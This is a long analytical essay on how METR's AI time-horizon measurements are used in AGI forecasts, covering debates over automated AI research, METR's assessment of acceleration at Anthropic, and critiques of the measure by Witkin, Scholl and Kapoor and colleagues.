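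As it stands, Todd's argument depends on the level claim, because he moves from weeks of software work to weeks of work in general. He then qualifies this argument. He accepts that messy jobs, and jobs that need a lot of background knowledge, are harder for AI, and expects AI to manage them later. He expects the same delay, which he puts at a couple of years, for higher reliability. METR's figures imply a somewhat shorter delay. An 80% time horizon a fifth as long as the 50% one lags by about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, and by about nine months if they double every four. If these delays are constant, as in the earlier example of contract drafting, Todd no longer needs the level claim, but he still needs the growth claim. He allows that robotics and original research insights may be much further off.

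*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI could max out METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Anyone who rejects the growth claim can accept the first. The author's best guess was a slowdown, though the median forecast was still only three years to AGI.

Anyone making such a forecast also has to decide which time horizon would count as AGI, since the chart doesn't show this. METR writes in its paper that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. One of the paper's authors commented on METR's announcement post that a forecast based on faster-than-exponential growth would have been too speculative for an academic paper. Forecasters therefore tend to pick a finite length, and their choice affects the date they predict.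 Getting from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes between five and six doublings. That is about 20 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, and more than three years at the older rate of one every seven months.

The chart has also made people more cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that extending straight lines did not justify expecting AGI before 2030, but its writer added in 2026, "It looks like I was wrong!" Both writers treated growth on software tasks as evidence about AGI, and so relied on the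 growth claim as much as Todd did. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI, has a different purpose in mind: a public measure that governments can use to see thresholds approaching. In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), he compares what AI policy needs with the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped lay the foundation for climate policy, and names METR's time horizons as one compelling candidate. The growth claim is enough for this purpose, provided that the thresholds concern more than software. When he draws implications for labor markets, he needs something closer to the level claim, because employers care about what an AI can do in their own line of work.

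Steinhardt adds that the right thing to measure is "less obvious" for AI than for the climate, where scientists understood how emissions lead to warming. The comparison has another weakness. Carbon dioxide mixes so thoroughly through the air that readings from one mountain in Hawaii track the level worldwide. METR's measurements also come from one field, software, and they can represent AI capability as a whole only if ability spreads from software to other fields in a similar way. The arguments about shared skills and a single ability are meant to show that it does.

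Journalists more often mention Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The New York Times opens its article with it, and even a critic, in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, describes the measure as a sort of "Moore's law for AI agents". The comparison can describe a steady doubling in software time horizons without any of the three claims, but readers who apply it to AI in general are assuming the growth claim. Moore's law mattered so widely because almost every program could use a better chip, and the comparison suggests that almost every kind of work will benefit similarly from whatever lengthens software time horizons.

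### The objection that software is only one field

A long trend in one field does not necessarily predict progress in another. Rein mentions that in the 1940s, multiplying ten-digit numbers was slow, skilled work for the people employed to do it, and that machines became very good at it soon afterward. Charting their progress at multiplication would not have shown when machines would be able to write a letter.

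The usual reply is that a calculator can only calculate, while the models on METR's chart already write letters. That is a fair answer, but it relies entirely on the models' generality, not on the length or steadiness of the trend. A long, steady trend helps to predict software time horizons. Someone who rejects both the idea that software tasks share skills with other work and the idea that a single ability underlies them has no reason to extend that prediction to anything else.

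Rein agreed that AI companies concentrate on software and that METR's figures therefore overstate what models can do elsewhere. But he said that if the methods that work for code are general, extending them to other work may be relatively easy, a matter of ordinary commercial development. In that case, growth on software tasks would still indicate growth elsewhere, but with a delay. He also argued that METR's tasks are varied enough that results on them should "hopefully" correlate with results on skills METR does not test. Filan suggested setting aside a fifth of the tasks and checking whether scores on the rest predicted scores on that fifth. Rein answered that the tasks set aside would have to differ systematically from the others, and that METR had not done this.

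The reply about training methods is easier to check, because it implies that performance in other fields should start to improve once companies focus on them. Todd is confident in the trend, but he names the condition most likely to fail, which is that reinforcement learning needs a signal indicating when the model has done well. A good signal is much harder to create for long, messy jobs that depend on a lot of background.

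## The view that software skill matters most because it speeds up AI research

Some people who take METR's chart seriously expect AI that programs well to speed up AI research, because building an AI model involves a great deal of programming. They don't expect software skill to spread to other work by itself, but they do expect the faster research to produce models that are good at everything else. On this view, a coding score can be important even if the model that earned it is bad at drafting contracts.

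An early statement of the argument appears in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). If trends held, agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and some economic models predict that automated research would then pack many years of progress into months. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Longer software time horizons show that AI is getting closer to automating the coding that AI companies do.
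2. AI that can do this coding will go on to do most of the rest of AI research, including deciding what to try.
3. Automated research will make AI improve much faster, even though research also needs computing power and time for experiments.
4. Faster improvement will bring high ability in every field, including fields where data are scarce and results are hard to judge.

The fourth premise is the weakest because it is about tasks without clear answers. Some evidence now suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but METR has measured the result mostly on tasks that do have clear answers.

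### How forecasters turn time horizons into dates

The AI Futures Project built its forecasts around a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when that will happen, the forecasters choose a time horizon that they think such an AI would need. They then estimate how much "effective compute" (the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) an AI with that time horizon would take. Their model simulates when the leading company will have that much effective compute and how automation speeds up research from then on.

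Forecasts of when AI will automate coding depend heavily on the time horizon they require. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Without any improvement in AI, this change removed about 1.6 doublings from the progress needed, or six to seven months at the forecasters' doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

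By August the forecasters were unhappy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upward, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. The forecasters therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

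The uplift method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. But the starting value is uncertain. METR's study of software developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4.

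All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The forecasters' own estimates differed more, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence except what AI companies reported about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before.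 Others at METR disagreed.

METR then studied Anthropic much more closely for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

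The main public estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

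Part of the case depends on models that the public can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. With only the released models, one could still argue for that explanation.

A speed-up supports the argument only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which attributes the gains the company could identify to human research done without significant help from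 AI. Both accounts can be true, since METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in the autumn of 2026, but then AI can't have caused the whole year's speed-up.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted items. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the figure is right.

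The argument from AI research was supposed to work whether or not benchmarks measure general capability, but its main public evidence that AI is improving faster is an index of benchmark scores. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. That limit is easy to miss in news coverage. Chan and Huamani (2026) begin their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mention "well specified tasks" only further down.

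### What the AI Futures Project changed in November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts much earlier and named the report as the biggest single reason. They calculated that AI was now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. This increase of 0.7 fits METR's figures, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months before the update, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of AI progressing that fast by November 2026 was less than 4%.

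The new forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of its arrival before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These are the dates that their methods gave for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

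| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

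The dates are close together, but most of the data behind them come from a single company, so they are not independent. The full model also needs a bold assumption to match METR's estimate. In its median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their earlier model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

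The forecasts also rely much less on time horizons now. In April the forecasters called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. The simpler methods in the table instead start from staff reports, automation data and estimates of research taste. Once researchers can observe how fast AI research is going, they have less need to infer it from a coding score.

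### Computing power, slow experiments and choice of direction

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI progress depends not only on code but also on chips and data, which AI assistance does not directly supply. Linch writes that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

Cotra works out roughly how much this matters. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so for overall progress to double, better algorithms must arrive more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of their product:

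rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, labor has to speed up by the square of the gain in discovery, so making discoveries two to three times faster requires labor to be four to nine times faster. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so each new one takes more work, and Cotra roughly estimates that the required labor speedup is now about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

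The match offers limited reassurance. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The calculation is still a useful guide to the size of the obstacle. On Cotra's figures, AI has to make researchers about ten times faster to make AI itself improve twice as fast, so a large gain in coding produces a much smaller gain in overall progress.

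Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. A coding benchmark gives the agent its goal, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent could have chosen a good one. An agent that quickly writes flawless code for a pointless experiment wastes computing power that another project could have used. METR fairly replies that research can speed up substantially long before AI automates all of it, with people choosing the direction and agents doing the rest. But the remaining human work would limit the speedup. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research labor could never go more than ten times faster, however good the agents became.

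### Davidson's distinction between short timelines and a self-feeding acceleration

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that many readers drew from METR's report: that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then accelerate out of control. Davidson updated strongly toward early automation, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realized, but only moderately toward an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

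For that to happen, AI's improvements to AI have to lead to further improvements even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. Davidson divides this loop into three steps: a more capable model supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable model. He now thinks capability increases labor much more than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labor.

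Davidson's view of how labor translates into total research effort changed less. Some economists hold that the slowest-growing input limits the rate of progress. Davidson thinks the evidence rules out the strong version of this view, because progress roughly doubled when labor sped up but computing power did not. A shortage of computing power could still hold research back later. Some new algorithms may also show their benefits only in very large training runs, which labor cannot replace. METR foresaw no such bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson only slightly raised his estimate of how much capability a given amount of research effort produces.

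Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose an improvement in AI used to take 12 months, and automation cuts this to six. If the improved AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, the next improvement of the same size might take five months and the one after that four. If the two effects cancel out, every improvement takes six months, so progress is twice as fast as before but doesn't keep accelerating. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster even without a self-feeding acceleration, and thinks the question of an explosion "could go either way".

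### Fields with little data or feedback

If a two- to threefold speed-up applied to all kinds of work, the time horizons for drafting contracts in the earlier example would double every four to six months instead of every 12. But METR's estimate comes from well-specified tasks and doesn't show that contract drafting would benefit as much. Automated researchers can find out within hours whether a new training method produces programs that pass more tests, but they might have to wait ten years for a dispute to show whether a contract protected the client, and most contracts never lead to one.

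Defenders of the argument can answer that learning from scarce data and delayed feedback is itself a problem in AI research. Lawyers learn this way, so it must be possible, and much faster research might reveal how. I think that is a sound reason to expect that AI will eventually learn this way too, but it doesn't establish how soon. Some feedback also takes a fixed amount of time. Doctors have to wait five years to learn how many patients are alive five years after a treatment, however fast researchers can analyze the results.

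The argument therefore supports using coding scores as an early sign of change. They are a rough sign, because the same gain in score can have very different effects on research. According to Davidson, a moderate rise in capability recently led to an unexpectedly large increase in research labor. Someone who accepts all four premises could reasonably expect the successors of the invented model B, which has a time horizon of eight hours in software and ten minutes in contract drafting, to draft contracts far better within a few years. Model B itself could still draft only the contracts that take a person about ten minutes, and it would get about half of those wrong.

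## The view that the scores say little about general competence

METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). A model like B, whose time horizon is 48 times longer in software than in contract drafting, would be consistent with that expectation. If contract drafting lagged software by two orders of magnitude, a model with a four-hour time horizon in software would have one of about two and a half minutes in contract drafting.

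The METR researchers behind the time-horizon chart hold a moderate form of the view that the scores are weak evidence of general competence. They trust the chart as a record of progress on software and research tasks, but object to much of what others infer from it. Stronger critics think the chart is misleading even about software, or doubt that hours of human work can measure AI ability across fields at all.

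### What METR's authors stand by and what they reject

In January 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, on how people misread time horizons. Kwa still believed in the core results, but thought many readers overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

METR applied its method to other fields and found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa gives poor perception as one cause. One weak skill can produce a gap that large, because an agent that often misclicks will fail to submit a form however well it has planned its answers, and a longer form gives it more chances to misclick. Kwa also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real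 world at about two minutes.

METR gives other reasons when it explains why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Employees rely on knowledge of their workplace that METR's tasks do not require. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, and no algorithm can score the results. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work.

Kwa warns that even in software, people cannot hand over every task shorter than an AI's time horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably get stuck in more complicated ways. If a programmer used to step in ten times a day for six minutes each time, and now steps in five times for ten minutes each, the time spent helping has fallen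 only from 60 minutes to 50.

Kwa is most doubtful about time horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. Kwa says there is no right answer as to which, because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person. This is a problem for Todd's forecast of a "digital worker" that coordinates with colleagues. Kwa also notes that changing a single parameter, which sets how sharply the trend bends upward, can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

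He stands by the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks. He also thought the paper's forecast of a time horizon of one working month in about 2030 was good, though METR's later measurements point to an earlier date.

METR rejects the level claim outright but does not dispute the ranking claim. It leaves the growth claim open, since it reports similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels. Forecasters can reply that a constant gap is only a delay, as in the contract example. Even a 100-fold gap would close in about two years at one doubling every 3.6 months. This reply works only for fields that keep pace with software, and a gap caused by weak visual ability may close at a different speed from one caused by a lack of workplace knowledge.

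### Witkin's case that the chart misleads

Witkin goes much further. He concludes that the METR graph "cannot be saved", and argues from four premises:

1. A benchmark can tell us whether AI will replace knowledge workers only if its tasks resemble their work.
2. METR's tasks differ from real work in ways that make them easier.
3. METR's human times come from a small, unrepresentative group who worked more slowly than people who know the job.
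4. The errors are larger for some tasks than for others, so they distort the growth rate as well as the level.

Witkin supports the second premise with METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every METR task, and no other agents are involved. Resources are rarely tight, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. A buyer negotiating with a supplier has none of these advantages. The supplier has its own aims, the budget is fixed, the buyer can't take back a careless offer, and the market price may change overnight.

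METR rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. That figure covers models up to early 2025, and the best models have since solved nearly all of the collection. METR's paper also contains a partial reply. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on both messier and cleaner tasks.

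Similar progress on METR's clean and slightly messy tasks doesn't establish that progress on very messy ones is similar too, because even METR's messiest tasks are fairly tidy. The tasks average 3.2 on a messiness scale from 0 to 16, and none scores above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The third premise concerns the people METR timed, whom it found mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task received a speed bonus, so Witkin reasons that most participants earned more by working slowly. METR also reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR tried its method on real problems from its own code, the staff who maintained that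 code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

That last result matters to employers because if a task that METR counts as five hours would take a specialist one hour, a five-hour time horizon greatly overstates how much of the specialist's work an AI can replace. METR says that its times are for people with little prior context. It also reports that the agents did about as well on these in-house problems as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The contractors' times were therefore a reasonable guide to what AI could do, even if they were a poor one to what a specialist would charge.

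That experiment also bears on another of Witkin's worries, that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the task families that METR used and found that 11 had public solutions, while in another ten the tasks themselves were public. If models had memorized solutions, they should have done noticeably worse on problems from METR's private code than the contractors' times predicted, but they did not. The experiment used few problems, though, so it can't rule out that memorization inflated the scores somewhat.

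The fourth premise matters most for the growth claim. METR had argued that even a tenfold error in its figures would not change the broad picture, and at one doubling every seven months such an error amounts to about two years of growth. Witkin answers that the error may vary with task length. Specialists might save little time on a two-minute task and a great deal on an eight-hour one. The longest tasks would then take much less time than METR estimates, and the growth curve would be flatter.

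METR's time estimates could be less accurate for long tasks than for short ones, but the effect on the long-run trend would be limited. According to Kwa's note for METR, task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but eight times too long for the longest, the true range would be a factor of 1,250, or 10.3 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become nine. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also found the doubling time robust, though it could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

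The apparent speed-up since 2024 is more vulnerable to measurement error. Going from one hour to eight takes only three doublings, and a twofold overestimate at the top would remove one of them. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, similarly warns that METR has not timed anyone on most of the longer tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it was published. One reader commented that the chart "clearly" contains some signal, and that critics should write down exactly where they expect it to fail. Another thought the human completion times hardly matter as long as the growth is exponential.

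Witkin's argument is strong against the level claim, including the narrower version that an AI can replace a specialist on programming jobs of a given length. Naam reaches a similar conclusion by comparing projections with data from inside AI companies. Witkin's argument succeeds against the growth claim only if the errors vary with task length far more than anyone has shown, or if AI improves more slowly at messy work than at clean work. It does little to weaken the ranking claim, because every model attempts the same tasks and mistakes in the human times don't change the order of the models' success rates. Leaked solutions could change the order, but only if some companies' models had learned more of them than other companies' models had.

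### Scholl's objection to hours as a common unit

Better timing would not answer Adam Scholl, who argues in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) that the trouble lies in the unit itself. The argument comes down to this:

1. Hours of human work can measure AI ability across fields only if the time a task takes people shows how hard it is, whatever makes it hard.
2. Tasks are hard in many different ways, and time does not put those ways on a single scale.
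3. No one has identified a single skill that everyday programming shares with abilities such as scientific discovery, so that progress in one would be progress in the other.
4. An increase in hours on programming tasks therefore does not represent any known amount of progress toward those abilities.

Scholl's main example compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three years to get through the Northwest Passage. It seems meaningless to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Other tasks, such as digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel or persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, are hard for other reasons. Scholl adds that "time horizon" does not help describe differences between people either, since no one would explain Isaac Newton's achievements by saying that he could do longer tasks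 than his colleagues.

The canal example is not a problem for METR, because its definition of a long task already excludes work that many people could divide among themselves. Persuasion and discovery are harder to dismiss, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

A result from programming lends some support to Scholl's second premise. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark gives each software task a price, which should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer would need. Kwa reports in a METR note that the price did not correlate with how often a model succeeded, and still does not know why. If hours can fail to measure difficulty within one field, there is no guarantee that they will measure it across several.

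Readers of Scholl's post replied most directly. One compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a language model's prediction errors fall as developers use more computing power and data. Researchers rely on these laws even though no one has derived from first principles why falling errors go along with better results on a very wide range of tasks. Scholl answered that the evidence is stronger for scaling laws than for a time horizon trend, and that it is unclear what even scaling laws imply about when particular abilities will arrive.

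Another reader took METR's follow-up work in other fields as modest evidence that the approach works across fields, enough to turn even odds into two to one, but thought it revealed "approximately nothing" about how good AI currently is at the abilities that matter most, such as inventing new science. Scholl accepts that a strange proxy can sometimes work. Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, predicts a surprising range of other mental abilities. Psychologists know this because they measured the correlations, and the case for time horizons would need similar measurements.

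If Scholl is right, the level claim fails, because it assumes that an hour of programming is comparable to an hour of other work. The growth claim could still be true, but there is no longer a reason to presume it. Researchers can measure growth in each field with that field's own tasks, and the doubling times might match even if an hour means something different in each. The ranking claim needs no common unit. Gregory Lewis makes this point in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), where he argues that scores can show which model is better but not how much better.

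### Benchmarks and training use the same kind of task

Scholl has a second objection, which he calls "benchmark bias". The designers of an automatic benchmark must know in advance exactly what would count as a solution. Scholl expects such problems to be easier than others on average, because a solution that people can specify beforehand tends to be close to what they already know. He notes that some famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions.

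Training makes the bias worse. A program that scores answers for a benchmark can also score them during reinforcement learning, so the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. A company can train a model on 100,000 broken programs, with software tests to score each repair. It has no similar test for whether a eulogy suited the family or a merger was wise. Models should therefore improve faster on benchmarks than on other work, even if no company trains on the benchmarks themselves.

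The designers' choice of tasks can also make the scores overstate general competence. According to Kwa's note for METR, they mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. Suppose models will soon learn to do half of all eight-hour jobs, but not the other half. A benchmark built only from the learnable half will in time show models passing nearly every eight-hour task, even though they can do only about half of all eight-hour jobs. Kwa says METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but he accepts that the selection could bias the results.

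If this argument is sound, it weakens the growth claim more than Scholl's argument about units does, because it gives a reason to expect software scores to rise faster than general ability for as long as companies train this way. The level claim would be wrong by a growing margin. The ranking claim would mostly hold for models released years apart, but it would be less reliable for models released within a few months of each other, since one company may have trained harder on code and another on conversation.

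METR's researchers do not really dispute the bias. Kwa writes that to keep automatically scored tasks from overestimating real-world performance at all, METR would need more realistic training environments than the AI companies have, "which is hard". The usual reply, which Rein gave on AXRP, is that the training methods may extend to other work.

The disagreement is therefore about whether what a model learns from those 100,000 exercises transfers to other work. The selection argument holds if the model mainly learns to fix broken programs. If it also learns to plan, notice errors and check its work, other abilities should rise as well, though perhaps more slowly.

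METR has also responded by adding tasks that no program can score. In its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on open-ended work

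In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They still call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they don't think it is overhyped across the board.

They also separate capability from its effects. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly AI improves. Even a perfect measure of general capability would therefore be a poor guide to how soon AI changes people's jobs.

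Their main evidence for the gap comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each question, along with $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

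The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed lines of research much like the authors' own, but they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts for review by AI tools, and these reviews identified many of the same problems that the authors later did. The agents added caveats to their findings but kept the same approach. This counts against the idea that long software tasks teach general skills, because such tasks are supposed to require abandoning dead ends and keeping track of time and money.

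Task length could explain some of the failure, though. The original authors had spent months on their questions. Even if software time horizons applied fully to research, an agent with a time horizon of a day or a week should usually fail at a task that takes people months. Questions that had taken the authors a day or two would better separate the effect of open-endedness from that of length.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues has other limits, most of which they discuss. It covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or scaffold probably doesn't explain them. But one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. The researchers plan to repeat their evaluations with newer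 models, which will be a better test of that.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' method had produced. Because these gains are measurable, a lack of automatic scoring can't fully explain the agents' difficulty with the task, which also required them to come up with a technique worth testing.

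Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development can answer both studies with METR's point that people can choose the direction while agents do the rest. But in doing so they concede that agents are much worse at choosing what to do than at doing it, so the reply defends their forecast of faster AI research without defending coding scores as a measure of general capability.

The level claim depends on the size of the gap between coding and open-ended work, and it already fails if agents can do the engineering for a research project but not the research. The growth claim depends on whether the gap is widening. If agents improve at open-ended work as fast as they do at coding, but from a lower starting point, Kapoor and his coauthors are describing a delay, and the slope of METR's chart would still be a fair guide. The ranking claim could hold whether or not the gap is widening, because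 the model that writes the best code may also write the best research paper, even if that paper is poor.

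## Is human time a sound scale for what AI can do?

Scholl doubted that anyone could compare an hour of programming with an hour of persuasion or discovery. Comparing tasks within software is easier, and METR's scale has to work there first. Software tasks that take people longer should be harder for AI, and each doubling of human time should add about the same amount of difficulty. If the scale doesn't work for software, it can't be of much use for measuring AI capability in accounting or law.

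### Difficulty for AI compared with human time

METR starts from human time and assumes that it shows how hard a task is. Nguyen and Fithian turned this around in October 2026. They took METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and then checked whether the human times agreed. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. A task that even weak models solve is probably easy, and a model that solves tasks most others fail is probably strong.
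2. Plot each task's difficulty against the logarithm of its human time, and fit a curve that may bend but may never go down.
3. Find the difficulty at which a given model has an even chance of success. The human time at which the curve reaches that difficulty is the model's 50% time horizon.

The first step uses a formula much like METR's, with difficulty in place of human time:

log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

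Here β, which is the same for every model, sets how quickly success falls as difficulty rises. In practice the calculation alternates between the first two steps, because a task's human time also helps to estimate its difficulty. METR's method amounts to forcing the curve in the second step to be a straight line.

Over the whole range, the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI well. Tasks that take people hours are much harder for AI than tasks that take seconds, and most of the curve is close to straight. But the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

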